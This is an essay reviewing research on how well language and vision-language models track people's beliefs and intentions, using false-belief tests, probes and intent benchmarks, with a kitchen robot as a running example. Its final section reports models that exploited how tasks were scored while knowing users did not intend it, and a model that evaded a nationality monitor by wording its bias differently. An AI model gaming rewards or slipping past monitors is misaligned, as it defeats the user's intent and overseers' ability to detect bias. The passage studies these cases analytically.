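Many tests of language models are written versions of the false-belief test that infants took with the melon. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer without attributing a belief. That rule is close to Butterfill and Apperly's registration. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the AI used such a rule, a fuller model of the person, or a memory of many similar stories.

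Small changes to a story can help to tell these apart. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, which found that such changes to standard stories could affect how well models did. In the mouldy crisps story, for example, the can could be made transparent. Mary would then see the mould, but a model that had merely learned the story's pattern would still predict that she pays.

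Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a similar problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines just as much when the owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Researchers can run this kind of test more easily on a language model than on a dog, because they can change one sentence and run the same scene again.

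The strongest evidence that models do more than match patterns comes from their internal activity. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads information from this activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which probes could read a character's belief separately from what the reader of the story knows. The probes also worked on tasks they hadn't been trained on. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions represented beliefs better. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism models use to go back to earlier information and track what characters believe.

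A probe can find information that a model never uses, so researchers also need to check whether changing that information changes the model's answers. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports such an experiment on models that handle both images and text. The researchers altered the activity of the parts of each model that responded most to the difference between true and false beliefs. This made the models more sensitive to differences between characters' perspectives.

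However, the same review reports that the representation of another person's belief shifts with irrelevant changes in wording, while the representation of the reader's view stays fairly stable. Both the model's internal activity and its answers are brittle. *CARD* (2026) reports less encouraging results for four models that interpret images. In scenes where some characters controlled a lever, no combination of model and test variant got more than half the answers right for both true and false beliefs about those characters. Altering the models' internal activity hardly changed the difference between the two scores on questions about intent.

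The evidence suggests that some models represent what other people believe and that the best can use this to plan, but they don't reliably use it when a question doesn't mention beliefs. A robot needs to keep track of both people's beliefs and their goals. Most of this work is on beliefs, and there is less evidence that models keep track of goals in the same way.

Researchers also disagree about whether a machine's understanding of minds has to work like a person's or only has to perform well. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, raises this question. One of the speakers, the psychologist Geoff Bird, called for researchers to abandon inadequate tests. For the robot in the kitchen, performing well is enough, provided that it also does so in kitchens where nobody has tested it.

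### How close the tests come to the kitchen

In the kitchen, the robot has to work out whether anyone acted, what they did and what they wanted. The tests hand over most of this:

| Test | What the system receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The word game of Quan and colleagues | Each player's clues and two possible roles | Who has which role |
| Goal recognition by Gusmão and colleagues | Some of the actions and a list of goals | Which goal |
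| IntentQA, used in *IntentVLM* | A video and a list of answers | Which answer |
| The short stories of Gu and colleagues | The person, the hidden fact and two answers | What the person knows and will do |

Some tests don't give models a list of answers to choose from. *How Well Can Vison-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (2025) has models describe in their own words what people in pictures intend. GPT-4 did best of the four models tested, all of which are now old. Many of the mistakes began when a model misread the scene. All four mistook a priest's robes for graduation robes, and one of the smaller models described bullying as an "amusing interaction".

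Open-ended answers are harder to mark. *Act2Intention* (2026) tests whether models can infer what phone users want from their actions on the screen. Small models with extra training on the task beat much larger commercial ones. But when asked to predict the category of a user's next intention, a large model without that training sometimes gave plausible descriptions that didn't match the official labels. The small models may therefore have done better partly because they had learned the labels.

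The test most like the robot's problem is *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026), in which models describe what a person did from images taken after the event. After 30 seconds, an ordinary picture shows nothing of the event, but heat and ultraviolet images still show traces of it. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could describe what had happened from these traces. Weaker models struggled to identify the materials the heat traces came from.

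A robot with a heat camera might likewise see a warm handprint on Mara's window frame. The print would fade within minutes, and it would show that someone had touched the frame, not what they wanted. The test was also about human actions, so the models reconstructing those actions had less need to consider that nobody had acted.

A better test would show the system rooms in different states and ask it to explain them without a list of explanations to choose from. People would have caused some of these states on purpose and others by accident, and draughts and faulty latches would have caused the rest. The people would write down their reasons at the time, and the researchers would check the system's confidence as well as its answers. They could also check what it did next, since a robot that is unsure whether someone opened a window to let out smoke does no harm if it leaves the window open.

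### Knowing what the user meant and doing something else

A robot can identify the right goal and still fail to achieve it. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tests systems that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Most of those built on vision-language models aimed for the right thing 80% to 100% of the time but completed the task far less often. The gap is mostly due to clumsy movement, as when a robot trying to do what Mara wants reaches for the correct latch and misses.

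It is more worrying when a system can do what the user wants and can say what that is, but does something else. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, questioned models that had exploited the way their tasks were scored. The models could say that the user hadn't intended this. The kitchen equivalent would be a robot that earns points for a silent alarm, takes out the battery, and agrees when asked that Mara wanted an alarm that works.

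Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for this behaviour, but a correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that the model was thinking about the user's intention when it acted. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model described the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this to hide what it was doing, or training could have left it with a habit of describing some people more harshly.

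The remedy depends on this difference. If a model has information about what the user meant but doesn't use it when it acts, a reminder beforehand might be enough, as it often was with the mouldy crisps. If it takes that information into account and goes ahead anyway, a reminder would give it no new information, and its developers have to change its goals.
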